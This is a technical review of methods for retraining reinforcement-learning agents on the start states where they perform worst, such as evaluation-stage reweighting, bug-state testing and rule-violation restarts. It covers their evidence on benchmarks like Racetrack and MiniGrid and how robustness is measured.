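# Retraining reinforcement-learning agents on the states where they perform worst: methods and evidence on robustness

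## Why a high average reward can hide states where an agent fails

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Developers usually judge the agent by its average total reward over many attempts. An agent can have a high average and still fail nearly every time it starts from certain situations.

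Targeted retraining is a family of methods in which the developer finds situations where the agent does badly and gives them extra weight in further training to repair such failures. Uniform training, the usual alternative, weights all eligible situations equally. Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight is worthwhile, partly because they measure success in different ways.

### A car on a grid

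In Racetrack, a car has to reach a goal line on a grid map without hitting a wall. The problem began as a pen-and-paper game and became a standard test problem in AI. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros et al., 2023) uses it as a very simple stand-in for autonomous driving, and it is small enough to show all the basic concepts.

The *state* is the car's position and velocity. At each step the agent chooses one of nine *actions*, which change the velocity by −1, 0 or +1 in each of the two dimensions. The ground is slippery, so with some fixed probability the action has no effect. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Here a neural network computes it. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for crashing, −5 for standing still and 0 for every other step.

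The *return* of an episode (one attempt, from start to finish) is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Gros and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a goal reached on the first step is worth 100 and a goal reached on the fiftieth is worth about 61. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows its policy (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). A low-performance state is one from which the current agent's expected return or success rate is low compared with other states.

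The last concept is the *start-state distribution*, μ: the probabilities with which episodes begin in each state. In this version of Racetrack the car starts at rest, with equal probability on any free cell. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as maximising the value of its initial state. Where the initial state varies, the quantity to maximise becomes an average:

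J(π) = Σ μ(s) V(s), summed over all start states s.

Failures in rare starting states barely lower the average. If a corner of the map holds 1% of the starts, failing every time there lowers the overall success rate by at most one percentage point. Neural networks add to the problem. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Restart Distributions* that a network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so a more accurate estimate for one state often means a less accurate one for others, and that the usual training objective favours the states the agent visits most.

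Gros and colleagues drew heat maps of a trained agent's performance from every cell of a Racetrack map. The agent did well from large areas and poorly from others. On their maze map, the worst areas included dead ends, where the car must first drive away from the goal to reach it. They say such an agent lacks *local robustness*, meaning good performance from every region of the state space and not only on average. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) shows how whole regions can fail together. On a 12-by-12 grid, the learned policy reached the goal from part of the map, but from much of the rest it ended up in a "competing attractor", a set of cells that traps the agent's path.

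Return can also mislead about which cells are weak, because it is only a proxy for success. If the car always reaches the goal from one cell, but only on the eightieth step, that cell's return is about 45. If the car starts from another cell right beside the goal line, reaches the goal 65% of the time and otherwise crashes at once, that cell's return is 47.5. A developer who ranks cells by return would therefore give extra training to the cell from which the car never fails. Raising the crash penalty is not a simple fix, because the policy learned to drive in circles when Gros and colleagues made the penalty very high.

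Well-trained agents can still fail from some starting states. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ran four well-trained agents from 100,000 random starts each and counted 226 failures in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 164 in Lunar Lander, 56 in Mountain Car and 112 with a simulated walking humanoid. They had chosen agents with between 1 and 500 failures, so these counts are weak evidence of how often trained agents fail in general. Reward can also hide how close an agent came to failing, since every successful Cart Pole episode earns exactly 500, whether the pole nearly fell or never wobbled.

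### Two places to change the weights

A developer can give an agent more practice in a weak region by beginning more episodes there. A *restart* is a training episode that begins from a chosen intermediate state instead of the task's ordinary start. In the notation of *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024), a restart distribution replaces μ. This distribution can be fixed, for instance uniform over the state space, or can adapt to the agent's experience. In that paper's experiments, restarts begin more often from states the agent has seldom visited. Targeted retraining instead selects states where the agent performs poorly. Gros and colleagues measure this performance in evaluation stages, which are pauses in training when they test the agent from many cells.

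Tavakoli and colleagues restarted the agent from states it had already visited, storing up to 20,000 of them in memory. Only 10% of the training interactions came from these restarts. The rest came from ordinary starts, so the agent kept training on the original task. The method needs an environment that can return to a stored state, which simulators can usually do and physical equipment can sometimes do with effort. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a robot runs scripted movements that reset the scene to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before it inserts a pin or seats a graphics card.

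The other place to intervene is the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which many algorithms draw their training examples. Each entry is a transition: a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The Atari-playing system that Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, took as their baseline kept the latest million transitions and drew from them uniformly, so each one served about eight times. Schaul and colleagues replaced the uniform draw with this probability for transition i:

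P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error. In its simplest form it is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the gap between the value the network predicted before the step and the reward plus the discounted value it predicts after the step. The small constant ε keeps every transition in play. The exponent α sets the strength of the preference: at 0 the draw is uniform, and at 1 it is proportional to the error. At 0.6, the setting Schaul and colleagues used for this variant, a transition with four times the error comes up about 2.3 times as often. The formula remains in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from it for training language models.

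Drawing some transitions more often biases what the network learns, so Schaul and colleagues shrink the update from each frequently drawn transition by a weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. They raise β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. At β = 1 the product P(i) · wᵢ equals 1/N for every transition, which is the uniform weighting again. So by the end of training, prioritised replay has stopped giving any transition a larger average share of the update. It changes the order and speed of learning. A developer who wants weak states to keep a larger share has to leave at least part of this correction out.

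A state with a low return can also have a smaller prediction error than a state with a high return. Suppose the current policy always crashes on the next step from some cell, though a better policy would not, and the network correctly predicts −50. The crash ends the episode, so δ = −50 − (−50) = 0, and the state gets almost no replay priority despite its very low return. Now suppose that slippery ground beside the goal line decides the outcome, which is 100 half the time and −50 the other half. The correct prediction is 25, so every transition there has an error of 75 or −75, which more replay can't reduce.

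Schaul and colleagues prioritise replay by prediction error, which they use as a stand-in for how much the agent can still learn from a transition. They warn that this measure misleads where rewards are noisy or some transitions are unlearnable. They discuss prioritising by return as a separate option, but their version replays episodes with *high* returns more often. Results for prioritised replay are therefore weak evidence about retraining on the states with the lowest scores.

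Replaying skids more often than they occur can make the network overestimate how slippery the ground is. Tavakoli and colleagues note that restarts avoid this distortion, since every transition after a restart comes fresh from the environment. But restarts change the average J that training maximises. This does no harm when each state has its own table entry, because learning about one state doesn't affect the others. With a neural network of limited capacity, however, the best policy for the new starting states may do worse from the old ones.

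### Scoring ten regions

Suppose a map has ten equally likely start regions, and an agent succeeds with probability 0.95 from nine of them and 0.15 from the tenth. Its mean success rate is (9 × 0.95 + 0.15) / 10 = 0.87, which looks respectable even though the agent usually fails from the tenth region.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, lies between these two numbers. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the expected value over the lowest fraction α of outcomes (this α is unrelated to the exponent in the replay formula). With ten equal regions, the worst-10% CVaR is the score of the worst region, 0.15. The worst-20% CVaR is the average of the two lowest regions, 0.55. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

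CVaR can equivalently be defined as the lowest average an adversary can produce by shifting weight among the cases, if it can multiply any one case's weight by at most 1/α. When α is 10%, the adversary can multiply a region's weight by ten, which is just enough to put all the weight on the weak region.

Variance across regions measures unevenness. In the example it is 0.0576. The table compares the original agent with three invented results of retraining.

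| Agent | Nine strong regions | Weak region | Mean | Worst-10% CVaR | Worst-20% CVaR | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.870 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.058 |
| Weak region repaired | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.930 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.004 |
| Repaired at a cost | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.852 | 0.60 | 0.740 | 0.007 |
| Strong regions damaged | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.735 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.038 |

In the last row, variance falls by a third, yet no region has improved and nine have got worse. An agent that succeeded 15% of the time in every region would have a variance of zero. Lower variance is therefore an improvement only if the mean or the scores in the weak regions don't fall. Gros and colleagues use variance of return across the map as their main sign of local robustness, and they sensibly report average return beside it.

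In the third row, the mean drops by almost two points while the weak region gains 45. The formulas in the table cannot show whether this is an improvement, because that depends on how serious a failure is and how often the agent will start in each region in practice.

The worst region alone is a crude measure. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying et al., 2022) warns that maximising the value of the single worst state can make a policy too conservative, and proposes CVaR as a softer target. CVaR depends on whether the cases are regions or episodes. The ten-region example uses the worst tenth of regions. The same agent fails in 13% of episodes, so its worst tenth of episodes are all failures and the CVaR over episodes is 0. Both values are correct, and papers report both kinds.

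How the states are divided into regions also matters. In Racetrack, Gros and colleagues treat each cell as its own region. In MiniGrid, a second grid-navigation benchmark, one region covers every direction the agent might face and every placement of six moving obstacles, so a decent score for that region can hide bad states just as the overall mean does. Lin and colleagues found that failures sometimes fill solid blocks of the start space and sometimes occur at isolated points, which a coarse division will miss.

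An agent can also score badly from a start by chance. If it truly succeeds 95% of the time from a given start, a tester who runs ten episodes has about a 9% chance of seeing two or more failures. If the tester then picks the worst scorers out of thousands of starts, many will be there through bad luck. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by testing twice. It samples 10,000 solvable levels (a level is one configuration of an environment, such as a particular maze layout), runs ten episodes on each to find the worst α%, and then runs the agent on those levels again to get the score it reports. In a simulated robot-navigation task, several training methods had similar mean success rates over all levels but clearly different ones on the worst levels.

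### Four meanings of "robust"

Papers on retraining tend to call an improved agent robust, and the word covers four separate achievements.

The narrowest claim is success in *known weak regions*, where the developer found the dead ends and trained the agent on them, and the agent now gets out. A broader claim concerns *rare cases of the training distribution*, situations that the ordinary start-state distribution seldom produces. Even observing these can take many episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. The median agent then failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random tests would leave more than a 5% chance of seeing no failure.

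*Unseen environments* never appear in samples from the training distribution, however large. Researchers often use hand-designed mazes to test agents on such environments. Rutherford and colleagues object that these mazes are arbitrary and prefer a large random sample of levels. The objection is fair, but a new sample from the same generator mostly tests rare cases and is weaker evidence of how an agent will perform in new kinds of environments.

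The most demanding meaning is success *against an opponent that searches for failures*. Uesato and colleagues built such an opponent by training a second network to predict which initial conditions would make the humanoid fall, using failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. It searched only among starts that the training distribution could produce. In the median case it found a failure after 33 episodes, even though the agent was very reliable under random starts.

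Testing can still find new failures after an agent has learned to handle the known ones. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search method, which reran the starting states that had made the agent fall during training. It found no failures in one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle those states, but random testing still found others from which it fell.

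## The case for training more where the agent scores lowest

The most direct form of targeted retraining sends the agent back to the states where it scores lowest. If a car keeps crashing when it starts in a dead end, the developer starts more training episodes there. Gros and colleagues developed a training method based on this idea in 2021 and published an extended version, *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, in *ACM Transactions on Modeling and Computer Simulation* in 2023. Meerkamp, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had tested an earlier form of the method in a master's thesis, *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020).

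An agent's average return usually climbs steeply and then levels off, after which the developer can hardly tell from the average whether more training is helping. In an example from Racetrack, Meerkamp describes an agent that had about the same average return after 70,000 episodes as after 90,000. In between, it had developed a weak region near the start of the map, from which it reached the goal less than a quarter of the time. Further uniform training might have repaired that region, but the developer could not have seen the problem from the average.

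Scoring the agent across states shows where it performs worst, and the obvious remedy is to train it more on those states. Direct scoring also finds states where the agent crashes and correctly predicts that it will. Prioritised replay neglects these states because it favours transitions with large prediction errors.

### How an evaluation stage scores the agent

The scores come from *deep statistical model checking*, the "DSMC" of the title. Model checking determines whether a system has a stated property, such as "the car reaches the goal without crashing first". Checking every state the system can reach soon becomes impractical. Statistical model checking instead runs many simulations and estimates how likely the property is to hold, with a bound on the error. "Deep" refers to the neural network that makes the decisions.

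When a trained network makes all the choices in Racetrack, the slippery ground is the only source of randomness, so a tester can run the car repeatedly from the same cell and count how often it reaches the goal. *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the research group's introduction to the technique, describes the network as a black box that receives a state and returns an action, so the tester doesn't have to analyse what happens inside it.

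The number of runs depends on the precision required. To estimate a probability to within a margin e, with at most a chance κ of a larger error, Meerkamp uses

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2e²).

With e = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, the settings Gros and colleagues use during training, this comes to 738 runs from each cell. A margin of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492. The guarantee applies to each cell separately, so on a map with 606 starting cells, as many as 30 scores could be off by more than 0.05 in a typical evaluation. Some easy cells will then get extra training by mistake. Meerkamp expects such errors to even out over many evaluations, since the method only has to favour the hard regions over the whole course of training.

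Most tasks have far too many states to test each one. Gros and colleagues therefore divide the start states into regions J₁, J₂, …, Jₖ, which don't overlap and together cover every start state. They choose one state from each region, the *representative*, and test the agent only from there. This gives each region J a score E(J) from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In Racetrack, a region is a single map cell with the car at rest, so the representative is the only state in its region.

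The score can be the expected return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or the probability of reaching the goal. The second option is one of the method's main attractions, because it lets the evaluation stage score the agent on what the developer actually wants, even if training uses a different reward. In Racetrack, the developer mostly wants the car to reach the goal, and the obvious reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. But agents learn badly from such a sparse reward. When Meerkamp tried it without discounting, an agent learned to drive reasonably well on a small map, then lost the skill completely within a few thousand episodes. He attributes this to the lack of discounting, which gives neighbouring states almost the same value, so that a small error in the network's estimates is enough to make it choose a bad action. Training therefore needs a substitute reward, such as the one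 with penalties and discounting.

The choice of score changes which cells look weak. In the earlier example, the car always reaches the goal in 80 steps from one cell and crashes 35% of the time from the other. Rescaling their returns from a range of −50 to 100 to a range of 0 to 1 gives scores of 0.63 and 0.65, so the method gives the two cells almost equal weight. If the score is instead the probability of reaching the goal, the cells get 1 and 0.65, and only the second looks weak.

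### From scores to training weights

Training begins with P ordinary episodes. After that an evaluation stage scores every region, the agent trains for L episodes with weights based on those scores, and the cycle repeats N times. The total number of training episodes is

M = P + N · L.

Gros and colleagues set both P and L to 10,000, so training takes 110,000 episodes with ten cycles on Racetrack and 40,000 with three cycles on MiniGrid.

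They offer two ways to turn the scores into weights. The *evaluation-based initial distribution*, or EID, changes where episodes start. The probability of starting in region Jᵢ becomes

p(Jᵢ) = (1 − E(Jᵢ) + ε) · β(Jᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − E(Jⱼ) + ε) · β(Jⱼ).

Here β(Jᵢ) is the region's base probability, taken from the task's original start-state distribution, and ε is a floor that ensures that every region can be chosen. Within the chosen region, each start state is equally likely.

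Suppose three regions have equal base probabilities and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the floor is 0.2, the value Gros and colleagues use. The weights are then 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. Dividing each by their total, 2.1, gives start probabilities of about 0.14, 0.33 and 0.52. Without the floor, they would be about 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60.

The floor also prevents any region from getting more than six times as many starts as another when base probabilities are equal, because weights range from 0.2 for a score of 1 to 1.2 for a score of 0. On the earlier ten-region map, where nine regions score 0.95 and one scores 0.15, the weak region would get about 32% of the starts instead of 10%. The 2021 version of EID had no floor, so a region with a perfect score got no starts until the next evaluation. Gros and colleagues added one after finding that it made training more stable and prevented *catastrophic forgetting*,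 the loss of skills an agent has already learned.

*Evaluation-based prioritised replay*, or EPR, leaves the starts alone and changes which stored transitions the network learns from. Each transition has the priority

(1 − E(J) + ε)^α,

where J is the region in which its episode began. The draw and the exponent α work as in ordinary prioritised replay. EPR needs a replay buffer, whereas EID works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

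Meerkamp prioritizes a transition by the score of the cell where its episode started. Meerkamp first tried using the cell the car was in at the time, but dropped this because it often gave priority to transitions that were of little use for learning. A cell's score describes a car that starts there at rest, so it may be a poor guide to how a car does when it crosses the same cell at speed. Replaying everything that followed a weak start also makes sense because the agent can only do better from that start if it handles the later states well.

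When training episodes start uniformly across regions, an agent that fails quickly collects little data from the situations where it fails. Either method can correct this imbalance. Suppose episodes from a strong region last 30 steps, while episodes from a weak region end in a crash after eight. With equal numbers of starts, the weak region supplies only 21% of the transitions. If the strong region scores 0.9 and the weak region 0.1, their weights are 0.3 and 1.1, and the weak region's share rises to 49%. Even this strong preference for the weak region only roughly equalizes the data.

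The weights stay fixed between evaluation stages, so a region that recovers early in a cycle keeps its extra weight until the cycle ends, and a region that gets worse gains no weight until then. Meerkamp evaluated the agent every 1,000 episodes and saw the scores of individual cells change quickly between evaluations, so he advised against longer gaps. Gros and colleagues use cycles ten times as long, so they test less but often train on outdated scores.

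### Results on Racetrack

Gros and colleagues used three maps. One, Barto-big, comes from a 1995 paper by Barto and colleagues. Gros's team designed the other two, Maze and River, to have more local structure and so bring out the problem of weak regions. Actions failed 50% of the time on Barto-big and River, but 10% of the time on Maze because its long, narrow paths are hard enough with less noise.

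The baseline was deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the return from each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. One version replayed stored transitions uniformly and another used ordinary prioritised replay. Both started each episode from a free cell chosen uniformly at random. All methods had the same network structure and number of training episodes, although that number excludes evaluation episodes. They also shared random seeds, so the first 10,000 episodes were identical.

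When the evaluation stages scored the agent by return, EID and EPR lowered the variance of return across the map in most comparisons. The largest reductions were about 40%, and the effect was clearest on Maze. Average return also rose slightly. Gros and colleagues also counted how often training visited each cell on River. The ordinary agent's training covered the map fairly evenly, while EID and EPR concentrated on the critical parts, as intended.

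When the agent was scored at each stage by its probability of reaching the goal, that probability rose on Maze and River. The gains were mostly larger in the dead ends, hard regions that Gros and colleagues had selected. The average probability did not improve on Barto-big, which they attributed to the map's simpler structure.

Gros and colleagues show these results mainly in charts, but Meerkamp gives exact figures for the earlier form of the method. He trained one initial agent on each map and continued its training ten times with different random seeds. From each training run he kept the version with the best average, retested it 26,492 times from each starting cell, and averaged the results over the ten training runs. He compared uniform starts with targeted starts (using the EID formula without a floor) and with targeted starts combined with targeted replay. The table gives the probability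 of reaching the goal, in per cent. The last column gives the highest probability any policy could achieve, which Meerkamp calculated with an exact model checker.

| Map | Whole map, uniform starts | Whole map, targeted starts | Hard regions, uniform starts | Hard regions, targeted starts | Hard regions, targeted starts and replay | Hard regions, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | 95.8 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
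| Ring | 93.2 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 96.5 |
| Narrow alley | 97.4 | 98.6 | 32.9 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| River | 82.0 | 84.7 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 89.2 |
| Maze | 87.1 | 93.0 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 96.0 |

In the hard regions, targeted starts closed about three quarters of the gap between uniform training and the best possible result on Maze, and a little over a quarter on River. The changes on Barto-big were less than one percentage point. On a smaller map from the same 1995 paper, the agent with uniform starts reached the goal 92.67% of the time and the agent with targeted starts 92.83%.

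Meerkamp offers two explanations for the result on the small map. The ordinary agent was already close to the best possible result of 95.41%, and most cells were about equally hard, so their weights differed little. Also, every episode that began in the larger part of the map had to pass through the same cells to reach the goal, so those cells filled the replay buffer regardless of the start-state distribution. Targeting low scores seems to help when difficulty varies a lot between regions and the routes to the goal don't all overlap.

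The method does best on the narrow alley map. Most of the map is an easy, roundabout route to the goal, but it also has a short alley where the car has to move diagonally one cell at a time and brake after every move. Braking fails 10% of the time, which makes the car crash. Even a perfect driver starting in the middle has to brake successfully five times in a row, so its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

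When starts are uniform, few episodes begin in the alley, and many of those end after a single action. The replay buffer therefore holds almost no data from the alley, and the agent keeps losing any progress it makes. With targeted starts, Meerkamp's agents found a way out in most runs, and success in the hard region rose from 33% to 74%. The average over the whole map rose by only about one point because the alley has so few cells.

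The alley also shows a weakness of using raw scores. Even a perfect driver fails there 41% of the time, so the method would keep sending the agent back to the middle of the alley long after it had nothing more to learn there. Meerkamp acknowledges this and would have preferred to use the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. He could compute that gap on small maps, but the best possible score is unknown in most tasks.

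### MiniGrid and other learning algorithms

MiniGrid is a more complex test of the method. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and must reach a goal while six obstacles move at random. In the version that Gros and colleagues used, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle. The selected hard regions are the narrow passages, where obstacles are difficult to avoid, and the cells farthest from the goal.

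With deep Q-learning on MiniGrid, EID and EPR both achieved a higher return than ordinary and prioritised replay across the whole grid, most noticeably in the hard regions. The probability of reaching the goal followed the same pattern. This is evidence that the method does not work only on Racetrack, although MiniGrid is another small grid with a fixed layout.

Gros and colleagues then replaced the standard network with a *dueling* network, which separately estimates the value of a state and how much better or worse each action is than that value. They tested it on only one Racetrack map, Maze, because ordinary deep Q-learning already did well on the other two. The average return over the whole map was roughly the same with and without evaluation stages, but in the selected hard regions both EID and EPR clearly raised the return and also raised the probability of reaching the goal.

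The hard regions could improve while the average hardly moves, either because they cover too few cells to affect it or because losses in the other cells offset some of the gains. Gros and colleagues report averages for the whole map and for the hard regions but not for the remaining cells, so it is difficult to say how much each effect contributed. For a developer who wants the car to get out of the dead ends, the result is a success in either case, but in the second the car performs worse elsewhere.

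On MiniGrid, the dueling network gained less. EID and EPR raised the average return slightly, and EPR did noticeably better in the hard regions. But when the evaluation stages used the probability of reaching the goal, EID scored slightly below the baseline on the whole grid.

The method did worst with an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good states are. This algorithm has no replay buffer, so only EID applies. On Maze, the ordinary actor-critic agent drove perfectly near the goal line but never found the goal from most of the map. EID enlarged the area from which the agent succeeded, but it still failed from most of the map, and its average return barely rose. The probability of reaching the goal increased significantly on Barto-big and stayed about the same on River. On every map, the actor-critic agents still performed much worse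 than those trained with deep Q-learning.

The formula helps explain this. Suppose an agent scores 0 on 90% of the cells and 1 on the rest. The failing cells already get 90% of the starts under uniform training, and EID raises this only to about 98%. Because the failing cells all have the same score, EID also cannot favour a cell just outside the solved area, from which the agent might soon find the goal, over one on the far side of the map. Low scores are therefore a poor guide to where to train when an agent fails almost everywhere, though they are a good one when it is mostly competent and has a few weak regions.

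### Best runs and familiar regions

The size of these gains is less certain than it appears from the charts. Results in deep reinforcement learning vary widely between random seeds, so Gros and colleagues trained several agents with each method, and in the 2023 article they report the best result achieved. This shows what a method can do when training goes well, but a developer who trains one agent needs to know the typical result.

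Comparing best runs also favours methods whose results vary more. Suppose two methods have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1 point for the first and 2 points for the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above average for the first method and 2.3 points above for the second.

Two other sets of results make it unlikely that the gains are merely an effect of this choice. The 2021 version reported averages over several training runs, with variance reduced by up to about 50% on Maze and River. Meerkamp's figures are also averages, and the gains on those two maps are large. But his ten runs all continued from the same initial agent, so they don't show how much the benefit depends on the initial agent.

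All these experiments tested the agents from the same regions that the evaluation stages had used to direct their training. On Racetrack the match is exact, since the heat maps show results for the car starting at rest from each free cell of the map it trained on. This is the right way to test whether targeted retraining repairs *known weak regions*, the narrowest of the four meanings of robustness. It gives no evidence of how the agent would perform on a new map, or when starting in a familiar cell at high speed.

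### The need for varied start states and good representatives

EID can only shift weight among an episode's possible start states. This suits Racetrack, where those states cover every position on the map. A game of chess always begins from the same position, so EID has nothing to reweight. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that neither EID nor EPR can be applied straightforwardly to a task with a single start state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) later introduced an extension called RARE. It adds restarts from states the agent has already visited and replaces the low score with an estimate of regret.

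The method also depends on how well each representative state reflects its region. This is not a problem in Racetrack, where each region has one start state, but a MiniGrid region has many. Even if only 20 empty cells were available for the six obstacles, there would be 38,760 possible placements, or 155,040 states counting the four directions the agent may face. If the obstacles in the representative state happen to be far from the agent's path, the region will score well and get less training, even if the agent fails from most of the region's other states.

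Gros and colleagues suggest that physical location will often be a natural way to divide the start states, and that developers could otherwise split the range of each state variable into intervals. Smaller regions make each representative more informative but add more states to test. Meerkamp considers this the major limitation of his approach, and writes that "our whole approach falls apart" without a set of test states that is both small and meaningful. Racetrack has such a set, the cells with the car at rest, but many other tasks do not.

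## Finding states to retrain on through tests, rule violations and past failures

If a task has no small, representative set of test states, developers can look for direct evidence that the agent went wrong, such as failing a test it should have passed, breaking a rule or dying. They can then restart training near where the error occurred. Each kind of evidence identifies different states, and some of these are not states where the agent performs poorly.

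### Comparing a state with an easier version of itself

A low score does not prove that the agent made a mistake, because the state may be hard. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, address this problem by testing states in pairs. One state in each pair is a *relaxation* of the other, so any solution for the harder state also works for the easier one. Suppose a MiniGrid room has six obstacles and the tester removes one. A route that avoids all six also avoids the remaining five, so the agent should do at least as well in the emptier room. If its expected return is lower there, the easier state is a *bug state*.

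This test works even if nobody knows the best policy. Let s be the harder state, s′ the easier one, V the agent's current expected return and V* the best achievable return. A bug then means

V*(s′) ≥ V*(s) ≥ V(s) > V(s′).

The first inequality holds because s′ is easier, the second because no policy beats the best one, and the third is the test result. The agent could therefore gain at least V(s) − V(s′) from the easier state. An agent that already drove Racetrack's narrow alley perfectly would have no bugs there, even though its score would be low. But the test detects no bug if the agent fails equally badly from both states in a pair.

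Eniser and colleagues build this test into training. Before training starts, a fuzzer (a program that generates many varied test inputs) creates a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs, depending on the task. Training then repeats these steps:

1. After every 2% of the training iterations, run the agent N times from both states in each pair. If the easier state gives the lower return in all N comparisons, add it to a collection of bug states.
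2. Start the next training episode from a random member of the collection with probability p, and from an ordinary start otherwise.
3. Update the policy as usual and recalculate p.

The algorithm adds a state to the collection each time a test flags it, so persistent bugs get more restarts. But it never removes a state. If five tests flagged a state before the agent learned to handle it, that state keeps five entries, while a bug that has just appeared has only one.

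Requiring all N comparisons to agree keeps false alarms rare, but it also makes the test miss many occasional failures. If two states are equally hard and their returns vary by chance, all ten comparisons will wrongly indicate a bug in about one in a thousand pairs. But if the agent always fails from the easier state and succeeds 90% of the time from the harder one, ten comparisons will flag the bug only 35% of the time. If it fails 60% of the time from the easier state and 20% from the harder one, they will almost never flag it.

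The restart probability adapts to how steady the agent's recent returns are:

p = α(1 − Δ).

Here Δ is the average change in return from one episode to the next, after dividing every return by the largest, and α is the maximum value of p, which Eniser and colleagues usually set to 0.5. Returns of 200, 180, 190 and 200 give Δ = 0.07 and p = 0.47. Returns of 200, 20, 180 and 40 give Δ = 0.8 and p = 0.1. The agent therefore starts from bugs more often when its performance is steady and from ordinary starting states more often when it is erratic. However, an agent that fails in the same way every time is also steady, so it starts from bugs as often as a competent one.

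Eniser and colleagues compared this method with standard training in six domains, with five training runs each. They grouped the policies they tested during training by reward and counted bugs within each group, so that they compared only policies with similar average performance. In Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, the guided policies clearly had fewer bugs at all reward levels. The benefit was mild in two MiniGrid tasks, Dynamic Obstacle and Go To Object, and in Go To Object it appeared only in the two highest reward groups. Results were mixed in the other two domains. At a simulated road intersection, one of the higher reward groups had more bugs than under standard training. In Bipedal, a two-legged walking task, most groups showed no difference.

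Guided training also produced high-reward policies slightly less often, a drawback that doesn't show up when policies are compared at equal reward. The bug counts came from the same pool of pairs that supplied the restarts, so they measure how well training repaired known weak states.

Eniser and colleagues suggest that in hard domains such as Bipedal, where training is unstable, practice on bug states makes the policy quickly forget how to solve the task from ordinary starts, so it goes back and forth without improving. They also warn that the agent may overfit to the few bugs in Go To Object. They lowered α to 0.35 there because higher values could reduce the return from ordinary starts.

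### Collecting the places where an agent breaks a rule

A developer who can state a rule can use it instead of pairs of states. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, with rules such as "avoid collisions" or "stay below this speed", which they call behavioural preferences. Their method, ε-retrain, relies on a cost signal from the environment whenever the agent breaks the rule. The conference version, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025), has the same results.

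After each violation, the method takes the state one step earlier and turns it into a *retrain area* by widening every number the agent observes into an interval of size ω. If ω is 0.05, a distance reading might become the interval 0.03–0.08. The method merges two areas if, for every observed number, the lower ends of the two intervals are within β of each other and so are the upper ends. The experiments use β = 0.03, so the intervals 0.03–0.08 and 0.05–0.10 are close enough, and the merged interval is 0.03–0.10.

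Merging similar violations spreads practice across different kinds of violation. For example, a robot's hundred similar collisions with the same corner form one area. Eniser and colleagues instead give a persistent bug several entries.

Each new episode starts in a random retrain area with probability ε and at an ordinary start otherwise. This probability begins at 1 and falls linearly, because a permanently skewed start-state distribution can trap training in a poor solution. It falls to zero in the theoretical argument, but in the experiments it fell to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and stayed there, the highest minimum that Marzari and colleagues tried. Once the first areas exist, roughly 69% of all episodes start in retrain areas under this schedule.

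Marzari and colleagues also prove a bound for trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), one of the two algorithms they build on. TRPO improves a policy by maximising an approximation of its return, which it calculates from states that the old policy visited. With restarts, the error of this approximation is at most

4d²γ / (1 − γ)² · [k(1 − ε) + k′ε].

Here d is the largest probability, over all states, that the old and new policies choose different actions. The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behaviour, and k and k′ are the largest absolute advantages after ordinary starts and after restarts, respectively. Marzari and colleagues argue that k′ cannot exceed k, so restarts never loosen the bound. But the bound applies to the return averaged over ordinary starts and restarts, so when half of the episodes begin in retrain areas, it doesn't rule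 out a lower return from ordinary starts. They acknowledge that the theory behind the bound does not hold for most practical deep-learning algorithms.

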